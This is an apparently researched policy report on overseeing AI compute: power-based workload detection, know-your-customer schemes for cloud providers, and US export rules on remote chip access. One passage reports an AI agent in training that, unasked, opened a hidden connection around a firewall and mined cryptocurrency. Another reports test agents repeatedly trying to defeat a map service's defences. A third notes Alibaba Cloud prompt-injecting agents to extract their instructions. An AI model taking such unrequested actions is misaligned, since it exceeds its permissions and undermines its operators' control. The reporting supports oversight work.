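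### Measuring from outside the machine

Readings from a chip are only as trustworthy as the software that reports them, and whoever controls the machines could forge the readings or replay old ones. A provider watching a customer on a virtual machine controls the underlying system, so for it this is a modest problem. The problem is serious for a regulator that wants to check the provider, or to check a company such as Meta that runs its own machines.

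Researchers have therefore tried sensors that the operator does not control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise because the chip draws less power while it waits for memory. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

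Putting a probe on every chip would be a large installation, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one power meter for a whole facility could detect a training run by its roughly once-a-second rhythm. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The best disguise hid training in 73% of recordings, but a full day of metering exposed 87% of the disguised runs. In a small real training experiment, the same disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

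These numbers come from a model of a data centre, and the inference part of that model has not been checked against real measurements. The meter also detects a rhythm that training produces, but processing a large batch of documents with a finished model can produce a similar rhythm, and so can some scientific programs.

Another approach is to check a chip's activity against what the customer has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded one chip's supply current while it was idle or running inference, then looked for departures from those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It needed no examples of forbidden work. But if somebody trains a model while the inspector is making the reference recordings, the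 monitor can later treat training as normal and give no sign that it has failed.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, for each piece of traffic. An inspector would keep only the hashes. Later the inspector could pick some at random and require the operator to produce the matching data, which a separate secure facility would check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, lists the paper among its 2026 publications.

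Random checks can be efficient. If an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. However, the device would not classify workloads. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Why most alerts may be false

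A classifier that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, 100 of which are reportable. The classifier catches 95 of those, but it also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which adds 4,995 false alerts. About 98% of the 5,090 alerts are false.

Even with a better classifier, one with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, about 97 in 100 alerts would still be false under the same assumptions. In practice the share would be higher, because their classifier detects training of any size, and most training is too small to need a report. Continuous monitoring would add more false alerts. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the provider would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain, because it is based on a single false alarm in one experiment.

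A provider can use billing records to reduce false alerts. It can exclude every customer who has too few chips to reach the threshold and classify only the rest. If 20 of the remaining 100 jobs are reportable, the 95% classifier produces 19 correct alerts and four false ones. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers first list the hardware capable of frontier training, then identify the customers who rent it, ask them what they are doing, and use the classifier to check their answers. Staff would follow up the uncertain cases.

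Classification is better suited to deciding which customers to question than to deciding which to punish. Even four false alerts could be harmful if each led to an automatic report to a regulator or a halted job. They would matter much less if each led to a phone call.

### What stays hidden

None of these measurements shows which model a customer is running, what data went into it or what the customer wants it for. A fraud gang's message generator and a retailer's chatbot can use the same open-weight model on the same chip and draw the same power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), a study of energy use, also notes that cloud operators have "limited visibility into the algorithms" on their systems.

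Some safety rules depend on these details. The revoked US order, for example, had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Two training runs of equal size, one on protein sequences and one on novels, might use power in much the same way. A provider could tell them apart by inspecting the training data, but Heim and colleagues consider routine access of that kind unacceptable. A provider can see more when it runs a managed model service, because the service handles the prompts and answers.

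### When traffic raises the alarm

A provider can sometimes notice dangerous behaviour without knowing what job is running. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to Alibaba, describes such a case. The team was training an AI agent, a model that uses tools and runs code to complete tasks, on Alibaba Cloud servers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from those servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

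The team first suspected a badly configured network or a break-in. The alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, so the engineers compared the alert times with the training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. In one episode it had opened a hidden connection from a cloud server to an outside address. Such a connection can let someone bypass the firewall and control the server remotely. The agent had also used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and the tasks did not require it.

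The firewall flagged the problem before the team's own training measurements did. But Alibaba Cloud's alerts showed only suspicious traffic, and connecting that traffic to the agent required the developer's logs. An outside provider could have cut the connection without knowing the cause, but finding the cause would have been harder if the customer had been mining cryptocurrency on purpose and had refused to share its logs.

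The services that agents connect to can also notice them. In October 2026, Tencent admitted that agents it was testing had tried more than 2,600 times in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service (Amir, 2026, *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*). The agents were trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo, and they replied to a message that researchers had hidden for them.

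### Confidential computing

Confidential computing might reveal some of the missing details without exposing the rest. It uses a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which hides code and data from the machine's owner. The processor can also issue a signed statement identifying the software running inside that area.

A developer could use this to prove that a model had passed a safety test. The developer and the regulator would agree on a test program. The processor would run it on the model inside the protected area and sign the score, along with hashes of the program and the weights. The regulator could check the signature and learn the score without seeing the weights. In principle, a developer could prove in a similar way how much computing a training run had used, or that the run had not used a certain dataset.

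Many current chips, including Nvidia's H100, have the necessary hardware, and cloud companies increasingly offer it to customers. The proofs are less mature. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested them in commercial use, and that methods for training runs lagged behind those for finished models. A proof also covers only the job inside the protected area, so it cannot show that the customer did not train another model elsewhere.

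The same protection makes a customer harder to monitor. A provider cannot look inside the protected area to investigate a complaint. Nvidia's H100 also switches off its performance counters in its normal confidential mode, because they could leak information about the computation. The provider still knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, and it can measure power use and the volume of network traffic. It could therefore still account for compute fairly well, but it would have fewer signals for classifying workloads.

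Customers buy confidential computing partly because it prevents the provider from reading their data. A provider that cannot read the data cannot hand it to a government, which may reassure foreign customers who would otherwise reject an oversight scheme run from Washington. To get evidence about jobs it cannot inspect, a provider could offer confidential computing on large clusters only to customers who agree to prove specified facts about those jobs.

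### Legal limits on looking

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what a provider may disclose more than what it may look at. A company that offers storage or computer processing to the public generally may not hand over the contents of customers' files and messages. It also may not volunteer other customer records to a government body. The exceptions include the customer's consent, the protection of the provider's own rights or property, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Authorities can demand information with a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on what they want.

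If a provider calculates that a customer has used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and suspects that the customer lied about it, the provider may question the customer or end the rental. Voluntarily sending the figures to the Commerce Department would be legally risky, because usage data probably counts as a customer record and an unreported training run is not an obvious emergency. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring such reports. A provider could also use its contract to ask customers to consent to disclosure.

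The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. This includes account holders' names and internet addresses, and any personal details in training data or prompts, but normally not a power reading from a company's training run. A cloud company usually handles its customers' data as a "processor", which must follow the customer's instructions. If it searches that data for its own safety purposes, it becomes responsible for the search and needs a separate legal basis, such as a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion.

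Cross-border reporting is harder still because US and EU law conflict. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American providers when the data is stored abroad. EU courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because the arrangements protected Europeans too weakly. To avoid this conflict, Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government.

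Contracts also limit what providers can see. Providers typically promise not to open customers' data without permission unless maintenance or the law requires it, and many log any access by their own staff. Taking detailed chip measurements for individual customers is unusual enough that a provider would need to explain it in its terms of service. Providers accept these limits partly for commercial reasons, since a developer whose model weights are worth billions will not rent from a company whose engineers can freely access them.

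Monitoring meant to prevent abuse can still lose customers' trust. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud used prompt injection to ask AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. In December 2026 it said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

### Three ways to stop a customer

Closing an account is technically the easiest measure. The provider controls the buildings, the network and the software that grants access, and it already uses these controls against customers who do not pay. Confidential computing does not prevent a closure, because a provider can switch off a machine even when it cannot see what the machine is running. But closing an account also stops everything else the customer runs in it, which might include a hospital's appointment system.

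A provider may also close an account too late to stop a training run. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training so they can recover from a crash. A customer who has already moved a recent copy elsewhere can resume the run with another provider and lose only a few hours of work.

Limiting capacity is gentler. The provider can refuse to add chips, take some away or slow the connections between servers. Slower connections mainly hurt large training runs and might hardly affect a small chatbot on one server. A limit also gives the customer time to answer questions before losing the whole job, so it suits cases where the evidence is a classifier's alert. It is less useful against the fraud gang, whose model needs very little capacity.

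Halting one model is the most precise measure and the hardest for a compute provider. The provider would need to know which servers were running the model, and it normally cannot tell without access to the customer's code or data. A list of hashes of banned models would not solve this, since changing a single weight changes the hash. If the customer identifies the servers, the provider can shut down only those. If the customer won't cooperate, the provider has to slow the whole account or close it.

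## What would know-your-customer checks on computing power involve?

A compute provider can identify a customer even if it cannot tell which model the customer is running. A know-your-customer rule modelled on those in banking would require it to do so, but the rule would have to specify which customers to check, since a cloud company may have millions and only a few of them train frontier models.

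### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking only customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. They suggested starting with a threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold in October 2023.

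The threshold would change over time. The government might lower it because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing, or raise it if better regulation or stronger public defences made a given model less dangerous. A fixed threshold would also cover more companies every year, because the computing used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly with industry.

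Above the threshold, the provider would ask a company for its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it, directly or through other companies. For each owner, it would collect a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. It would then check these details against official registries. Because the customer would have to be a real legal entity, an AI system trying to rent chips for itself would also fail the check.

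The customer would say in general terms what the computing was for and whether it planned to rent any of it to others. The provider would watch for changes, such as a contract that grew beyond the stated project or usage that looked like training when the customer had declared inference. It would also record every decision to grant or refuse computing above the threshold.

Providers would have to report customers who match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. The profile might include being on a US sanctions list, having unclear sources of funding, having strong links to a "country of concern", and requesting far more computing power than today's leading models need. Reports would go to a new unit in the Commerce Department, which could order the provider to pause or end the service. Reporting a customer would not automatically cut them off. Egan and Heim also want an export rule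 that explicitly bans unlicensed sales of above-threshold computing power to organisations on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions.

### One customer, from contract to report

Suppose a fictional start-up called Corvane rents 20,000 chips for two months, then renews from month to month. The government has set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. With chips like those in the previous section, running at 40% of their maximum speed, Corvane uses about 7 × 10²³ operations a day. The first contract reaches only 41% of the threshold, so the provider runs only its usual credit checks.

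Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. Corvane passes 50% on day 73, and the provider asks Corvane for its papers. The papers show that a foreign holding company owns 30% of Corvane and that one man owns all of the holding company. He therefore counts as a beneficial owner and has to supply his personal details. The registries confirm these details, and he is on no sanctions list.

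One of Corvane's directors also holds a post at a university in a country of concern, and nobody can explain where the holding company got its money. Both facts match the high-risk profile, so the provider reports Corvane to the Commerce Department. On day 116 Corvane passes 80% of the threshold. Officials might let it continue, ask more questions or order a pause. If Corvane has still not completed the checks when it reaches the threshold itself on day 145, the provider must end its access.

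Corvane may have done nothing wrong, and its model may be smaller than its total computing use suggests. Egan and Heim note that, with experiments and repeated attempts, a project can use two to four times as much computing in total as the training run alone. A customer who reaches 10²⁶ operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵.

Corvane could also have rented 10,000 chips from each of two providers, and neither would have seen it pass even the 50% warning until day 145. Splitting one training run this way is technically awkward because the chips need fast connections, but a company could train a model with one provider and test variants with another. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers who split their work. Antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so they ask the government for guidance. They also point to cryptographic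 methods that let two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

The scheme is based on the assumption that surprises like Corvane will be rare. A customer who spends tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team and reserves scarce chips in advance. Most customers should be far below the threshold or clearly above it from the start.

### American attempts since 2021

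The US government considered customer checks before frontier AI became a political concern. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to attack American targets, so on 19 January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports when a foreign customer used American infrastructure to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. A separate part required companies to report the existence and location of very large computing clusters to the government.

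In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the two sets of customer duties. The identity checks would have applied to any amount of computing, so they would have covered a foreign student renting one small server as well as a foreign AI laboratory. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, identify beneficial owners, and certify their procedures to the department every year. They would have had 15 days to report a training run covered by the rule. A provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have obtained an exemption from the identity checks.

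Trade groups for cloud and hosting companies objected that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign without checking everyone. They warned that honest foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States, while criminals would use stolen identities. They also doubted that a company renting out chips could judge whether a customer's model would be useful to hackers. Privacy advocates worried about new stores of identity documents and about people, such as dissidents, who have good reasons to rent a server anonymously.

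The rule is still a proposal, and in December 2026 Microsoft was still asking for a binding duty. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction behind the AI reports but left his own 2021 order in place. The Commerce Department could probably finalize the identity checks for foreign customers under that 2021 order without waiting for Congress. Checks on American customers would need another legal basis.

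California nearly imposed a narrower duty that covered customers of any nationality. Its bill SB 1047 applied to operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips of the kind Corvane rents. Before a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years for the state's attorney general and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

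A cluster of the minimum size, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would take about 29 days to reach the bill's 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, regulates developers and does not require cloud companies to check their customers.

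### Microsoft's proposal

In its voluntary commitments to the White House, Microsoft (2023) promised to support an expanded form of KYC and a licensing system for highly capable models. It returned to the subject in the white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published on 8 December 2026, and its president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027.

In the white paper, Microsoft wants providers to identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access. It also wants them to check whether later activity suggests a hacked account, an attempt to evade the rules or serious misuse. Including special access goes beyond Egan and Heim's scheme because the checks could apply to customers of a managed model service who use very little computing power, such as somebody who wants a model with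 its cybersecurity safeguards removed.

According to the IT news site KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, the checks would be modelled on anti-money-laundering rules and cover intermediaries. Microsoft says it already applies checks in proportion to risk on its Foundry service. It also wants countries to agree on common minimum standards, including when to examine a customer more closely and what records to keep. Separately, the white paper would let governments restrict access to computing where necessary for AI activities they consider too dangerous for private companies to control alone. In practice, cloud companies would probably have to apply these restrictions.

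Smith presents customer checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models, The News International reports. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that Microsoft would apply mandatory government testing only at the "true frontier" and exempt open-weight models, to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. KBY Technologies describes a narrower exemption, for open-weight models below the frontier. Under either version, many models that anyone can download would be released without a government test. The company that rents out the chips can act in cases where the developer of a downloaded model cannot.

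Microsoft would gain from this arrangement. A company that runs an open-weight model needs chips, so the spread of such models gives cloud companies customers beyond a few large AI developers. Lighter rules for the models would help that business grow. A duty to check customers would also cost Microsoft relatively little, since it already has a system for doing so. Microsoft says that larger providers should share their tools with smaller ones, which would lower the smaller companies' costs but might leave them dependent on a competitor.

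Some of Smith's other ideas would cost Microsoft money. Constantin reports that Smith asked lawmakers to consider limiting how much computing private companies use at the absolute frontier. Smith also suggested on television that by 2029 or 2030 such computing might belong in a national laboratory rather than at Microsoft or Amazon. A company interested only in selling more chip time would have little reason to suggest this, though doing so in an interview has not yet cost Microsoft any money.

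The proposal is weaker in how well its checks match the risks. Customer checks could catch a large group that rented thousands of chips to retrain an open-weight model for attacks, but the fraud gang that writes to pensioners needs far less than "frontier-scale compute". To catch the gang, the government would have to set a much lower threshold, which would bring back most of the objections to the 2024 rule.

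| | Egan and Heim | Commerce Department's proposed rule | SB 1047 | Microsoft's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers? | Any who use frontier-scale computing | Foreign customers of any size | Any who use enough computing to train a covered model | Any who obtain frontier-scale computing or access to high-risk capabilities |
| What would the government receive? | Reports on high-risk customers | Reports on certain training runs and yearly certifications | Records, when the attorney general asks | Reports of questionable behaviour |
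| Status in December 2026 | Research proposal | Never finalised | Vetoed in 2024 | Request to Congress |

The AI bills already before Congress focus on developers. In December 2026, the news site Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These measures would not by themselves require cloud companies to check who rents their chips. However, a regulator in the Commerce Department would be well placed to run such checks, since Egan and Heim put their scheme there too.

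President Trump could veto any of these. KBY Technologies relays press reports that his administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto even a bipartisan bill. In September 2026 the administration instead obtained voluntary safety standards, which Trump called "morally binding", from six leading AI companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

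### What banks have learned

Egan and Heim take their model from banking, where such checks have had mixed results. American banks had reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce them for more than a decade and few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and customers tried harder to avoid them. Because banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people split large sums into smaller deposits. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Corvane's use of two providers would be the computing equivalent, and Egan and Heim accept that publishing a threshold encourages it.

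Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. That is almost 180 times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget allocated to FinCEN, the Treasury unit that collects the reports and enforces the rules. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools.

Much of the work banks do to detect suspicious activity leads to no follow-up from law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, fewer than two alerts in a thousand led to follow-up. Banks have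 an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful, and a report can be useful years later even if law enforcement never contacts the bank. Still, the figures suggest that banks report defensively, because the law punishes them for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer.

Evidence on whether banks' customer checks reduce crime is poor, because nobody knows how much laundering they deter. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. But criminal investigators at the US tax authority say that most of their cases involve someone named in a report filed by a bank. These reports seem to help investigators build cases more than they stop laundering.

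Egan and Heim's scheme has an advantage over banks' checks because it would cover far fewer customers. Banks search millions of small transactions for a few bad ones, and that volume accounts for much of what the checks cost. A compute provider would examine perhaps a few dozen customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars, so a trained person could read every file. The Commerce Department's rule would have been more like banking, because providers would have had to check many small customers with little information about each.

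Know-your-customer checks are harder for computing than for banking in another respect. A bank looks for money that comes from a crime, and courts have spent decades deciding what counts. Training a large model is legal, and there is no settled list of what makes a training run suspicious. A provider would therefore rely on who the customer is and where its money and directors come from. Those facts are easy to check but only loosely related to whether the model will hurt anyone.

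### Shell companies and resellers

A buyer can hide behind a shell company, a business that exists mainly on paper. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected a new American register of company owners to make this harder. FinCEN opened the register in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies created in the United States. A provider could still require the owners' names, but it would have less official information to check them against. Five partners with 20% each would also fall below the 25% threshold for ownership, though any of them with substantial control would still count as an owner.

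Because so few organisations want this much computing power, government investigators could also carry out their own spot checks on them. A visit to a company's office could expose a false identity that would go unnoticed among a million small accounts. Egan and Heim also propose paying rewards to employees who report violations.

Checking direct customers doesn't identify those who rent through resellers. A reseller might rent 20,000 chips and divide them among 40 customers, but the provider would see one large, genuine customer and know nothing about the 40. Hyperscalers also rent chips from neoclouds, so three or four companies may stand between a data centre and the person training a model. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate who is subletting. The Commerce Department's rule would have gone further by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks.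 A workable law would have to specify which company in the chain does the checking, preferably the one that deals with the final user.

Customers could also take their business to a country without checks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are large enough for a major training run. They add that American companies own most of these and that about a quarter of all data centres are in Europe. An American rule alone would therefore cover much of the market at first, but could cover less of it as other countries built more data centres. Egan and Heim propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards and names countries that do not meet them. The United States could press reluctant countries by withholding chips, though Egan and Heim would try diplomacy first.

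### Small providers and private customers

A rule with a high computing threshold would burden small clouds less than a broad rule. A company with 500 chips cannot supply a frontier training run, so it would have no customers to check under such a threshold. Egan and Heim had in mind Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, which can afford compliance staff. But some neoclouds now rent out tens of thousands of chips with far fewer employees than a hyperscaler, so they may not have large legal departments. Shared tools or a common checking service might help them more than an exemption.

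Concerns about surveillance also depend on how the checks are designed. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider does not read code, data or prompts, and the Commerce Department learns only about customers who match the high-risk profile. That is much less intrusive than reviewing conversations. The profile is more troubling, because it treats a director's university post or an internet address abroad as a warning sign. A legitimate start-up founded by Chinese researchers could match several of its criteria. An official who receives the report can clear the company in an afternoon, but a provider that fears penalties might refuse to serve it, as banks have done with charities that work abroad.

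### Too few customers to matter?

Egan and Heim present the small number of affected customers as an advantage, since it keeps costs low and leaves ordinary users alone. Critics can use the same fact to argue that identity checks would reveal little. Most customers above the threshold are famous companies that already publish their models and talk to governments, and their providers already know them well. Anthropic, for example, is already known to train large models.

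The scheme is meant to identify customers who are not already well known. A foreign military laboratory that wanted to train a frontier model would have good reason to rent computing power through a front company, and a sales team would currently have little reason to ask who owned that company as long as it paid its bills. Checks would be very useful even if they cleared 40 well-known developers and exposed only one such buyer. A regulator could also use the records to confirm what the well-known developers said about their own training runs.

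The scheme would do very little about danger below the threshold. Egan and Heim concede that some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or help with cyberattacks, but they leave these to other safeguards. The scheme also leaves out inference, so a customer who used 20,000 chips to run a million copies of an AI agent would face no check unless the government extended the rules. This gap matters more than it did in 2023, because AI agents can now do days of skilled work, and someone who wants to misuse them at scale does not need to train a model.

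As a middle course, Egan and Heim suggest light checks on all infrastructure customers, under something like the 2021 order, and full checks on owners and purposes above the threshold. The light checks might require little more than a verified name and a working payment method. They would give investigators a lead after a fraud, but they would end anonymous cloud accounts and would rarely prevent the fraud itself, because criminals who can steal people's savings can usually steal an identity too.

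## What does US export law already demand of companies that rent out AI chips?

Since 19 November 2026, US export law has restricted how much AI computing a data centre abroad may rent to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The operator has to find out which of its customers are from those countries, although the United States has never finalised a general rule that makes cloud companies identify their customers.

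The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it did not treat renting as a sale. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy 1,000 chips could therefore rent them from a data centre in Singapore, apparently without anyone breaking the law.

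The Biden administration tried to close this rental route in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule was also meant to restrict Chinese access to computing through offshore data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the route stayed largely open for another 18 months.

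### How the known cases came to light

Shenzhen University's use of AWS is the best-documented rental. The chips were Nvidia A100s and H100s, according to the article in Issues. Reuters, which found the tender document in 2024, reported that the contract was worth about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) and that the university had bought access through an intermediary. AWS's direct customer was therefore another company, so checking only the account holder's identity might not have revealed the university's involvement. Journalists could find the contract because the university, a public institution, had published it, which a private company probably would not have done.

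The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is much larger and less settled. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and adds that some of the chips may have ended up in China. US officials suspect the company of passing chips on, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, but the suspicion remains unproven. Nvidia knew who its customer was but may not have known where the chips went afterwards or who used them. If a cloud platform is itself a front, its checks on its own customers do not help.

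Smuggling AI chips leaves evidence such as shipping papers and missing servers. In 2026 American prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro over about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, as Stan (2026) notes in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Renting out chips moves no hardware, so most of the evidence is in the provider's customer records, which the government has no regular way of seeing.

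### Customer checks as a condition of sale

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made checks on remote users a condition of some chip exports to China. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), mainly loosened the controls. BIS used to refuse applications to send Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China or Macau by default, and it now decides them case by case.

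In return, the exporter must describe the know-your-customer procedures the buyer will use to keep military and other prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. It must also list any intended remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

Further conditions apply if the buyer plans to rent out the chips. The exporter must verify that the buyer and its customers will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its customers also may not give military users remote access to those models. Read literally, the restriction on transferring weights could stop customers from releasing open-weight models, which many Chinese developers publish. It would be hard to enforce because compute providers normally cannot see their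 customers' weights.

The buyer's own staff in China would carry out the checks. BIS says it will routinely confirm what exporters certify, but it could hardly inspect a Chinese data centre without Chinese cooperation. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says industry, the administration and Congress are hotly debating whether the controls are too weak or so strict that they make sales effectively impossible. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

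The January rule also left in place BIS's presumption that it would refuse chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese developer therefore might get H200s for its offices in Shanghai but had almost no chance of getting them for a subsidiary in Malaysia, even though the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian neocloud.

### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with those rentals. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect before the public had a chance to comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's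 official term for AI.)

Under the rule's new section 744.24, permission to ship a chip depends on who will use it remotely, but the rule does not declare that renting out the chip is an export. The section covers anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, sends it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chip will be used in a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company from Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

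Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A chip distributor therefore can't protect itself by never asking a neocloud about its customers. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. In practice, this is a know-your-customer duty that also affects customers from elsewhere, because an operator can't tell which of them have a Chinese parent without checking.

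### Twelve million units of processing performance

A volume of computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore largely solves the problem of chips that have several maximum speeds.

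Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* allows a check on that figure. It equates a quota of 790,000,000 TPP in the AI Diffusion Rule with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. The threshold in the November rule is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

With Nvidia's newer B300, which is several times faster at its lowest precision, a little over 200 chips would probably be enough.

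TPP measures the capacity a customer can use, while the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ apply to the total operations in a training run. An operator can check capacity from a list of its chips and contracts, without estimating how heavily the chips were used or determining whether the customer was training or running a model. The November rule also covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. If each chip ran at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed assumed in earlier examples, 760 chips would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

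Several data centers can count together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies to "linked data centers", which their operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The table shows how the rule applies to a neocloud that rents out H100s.

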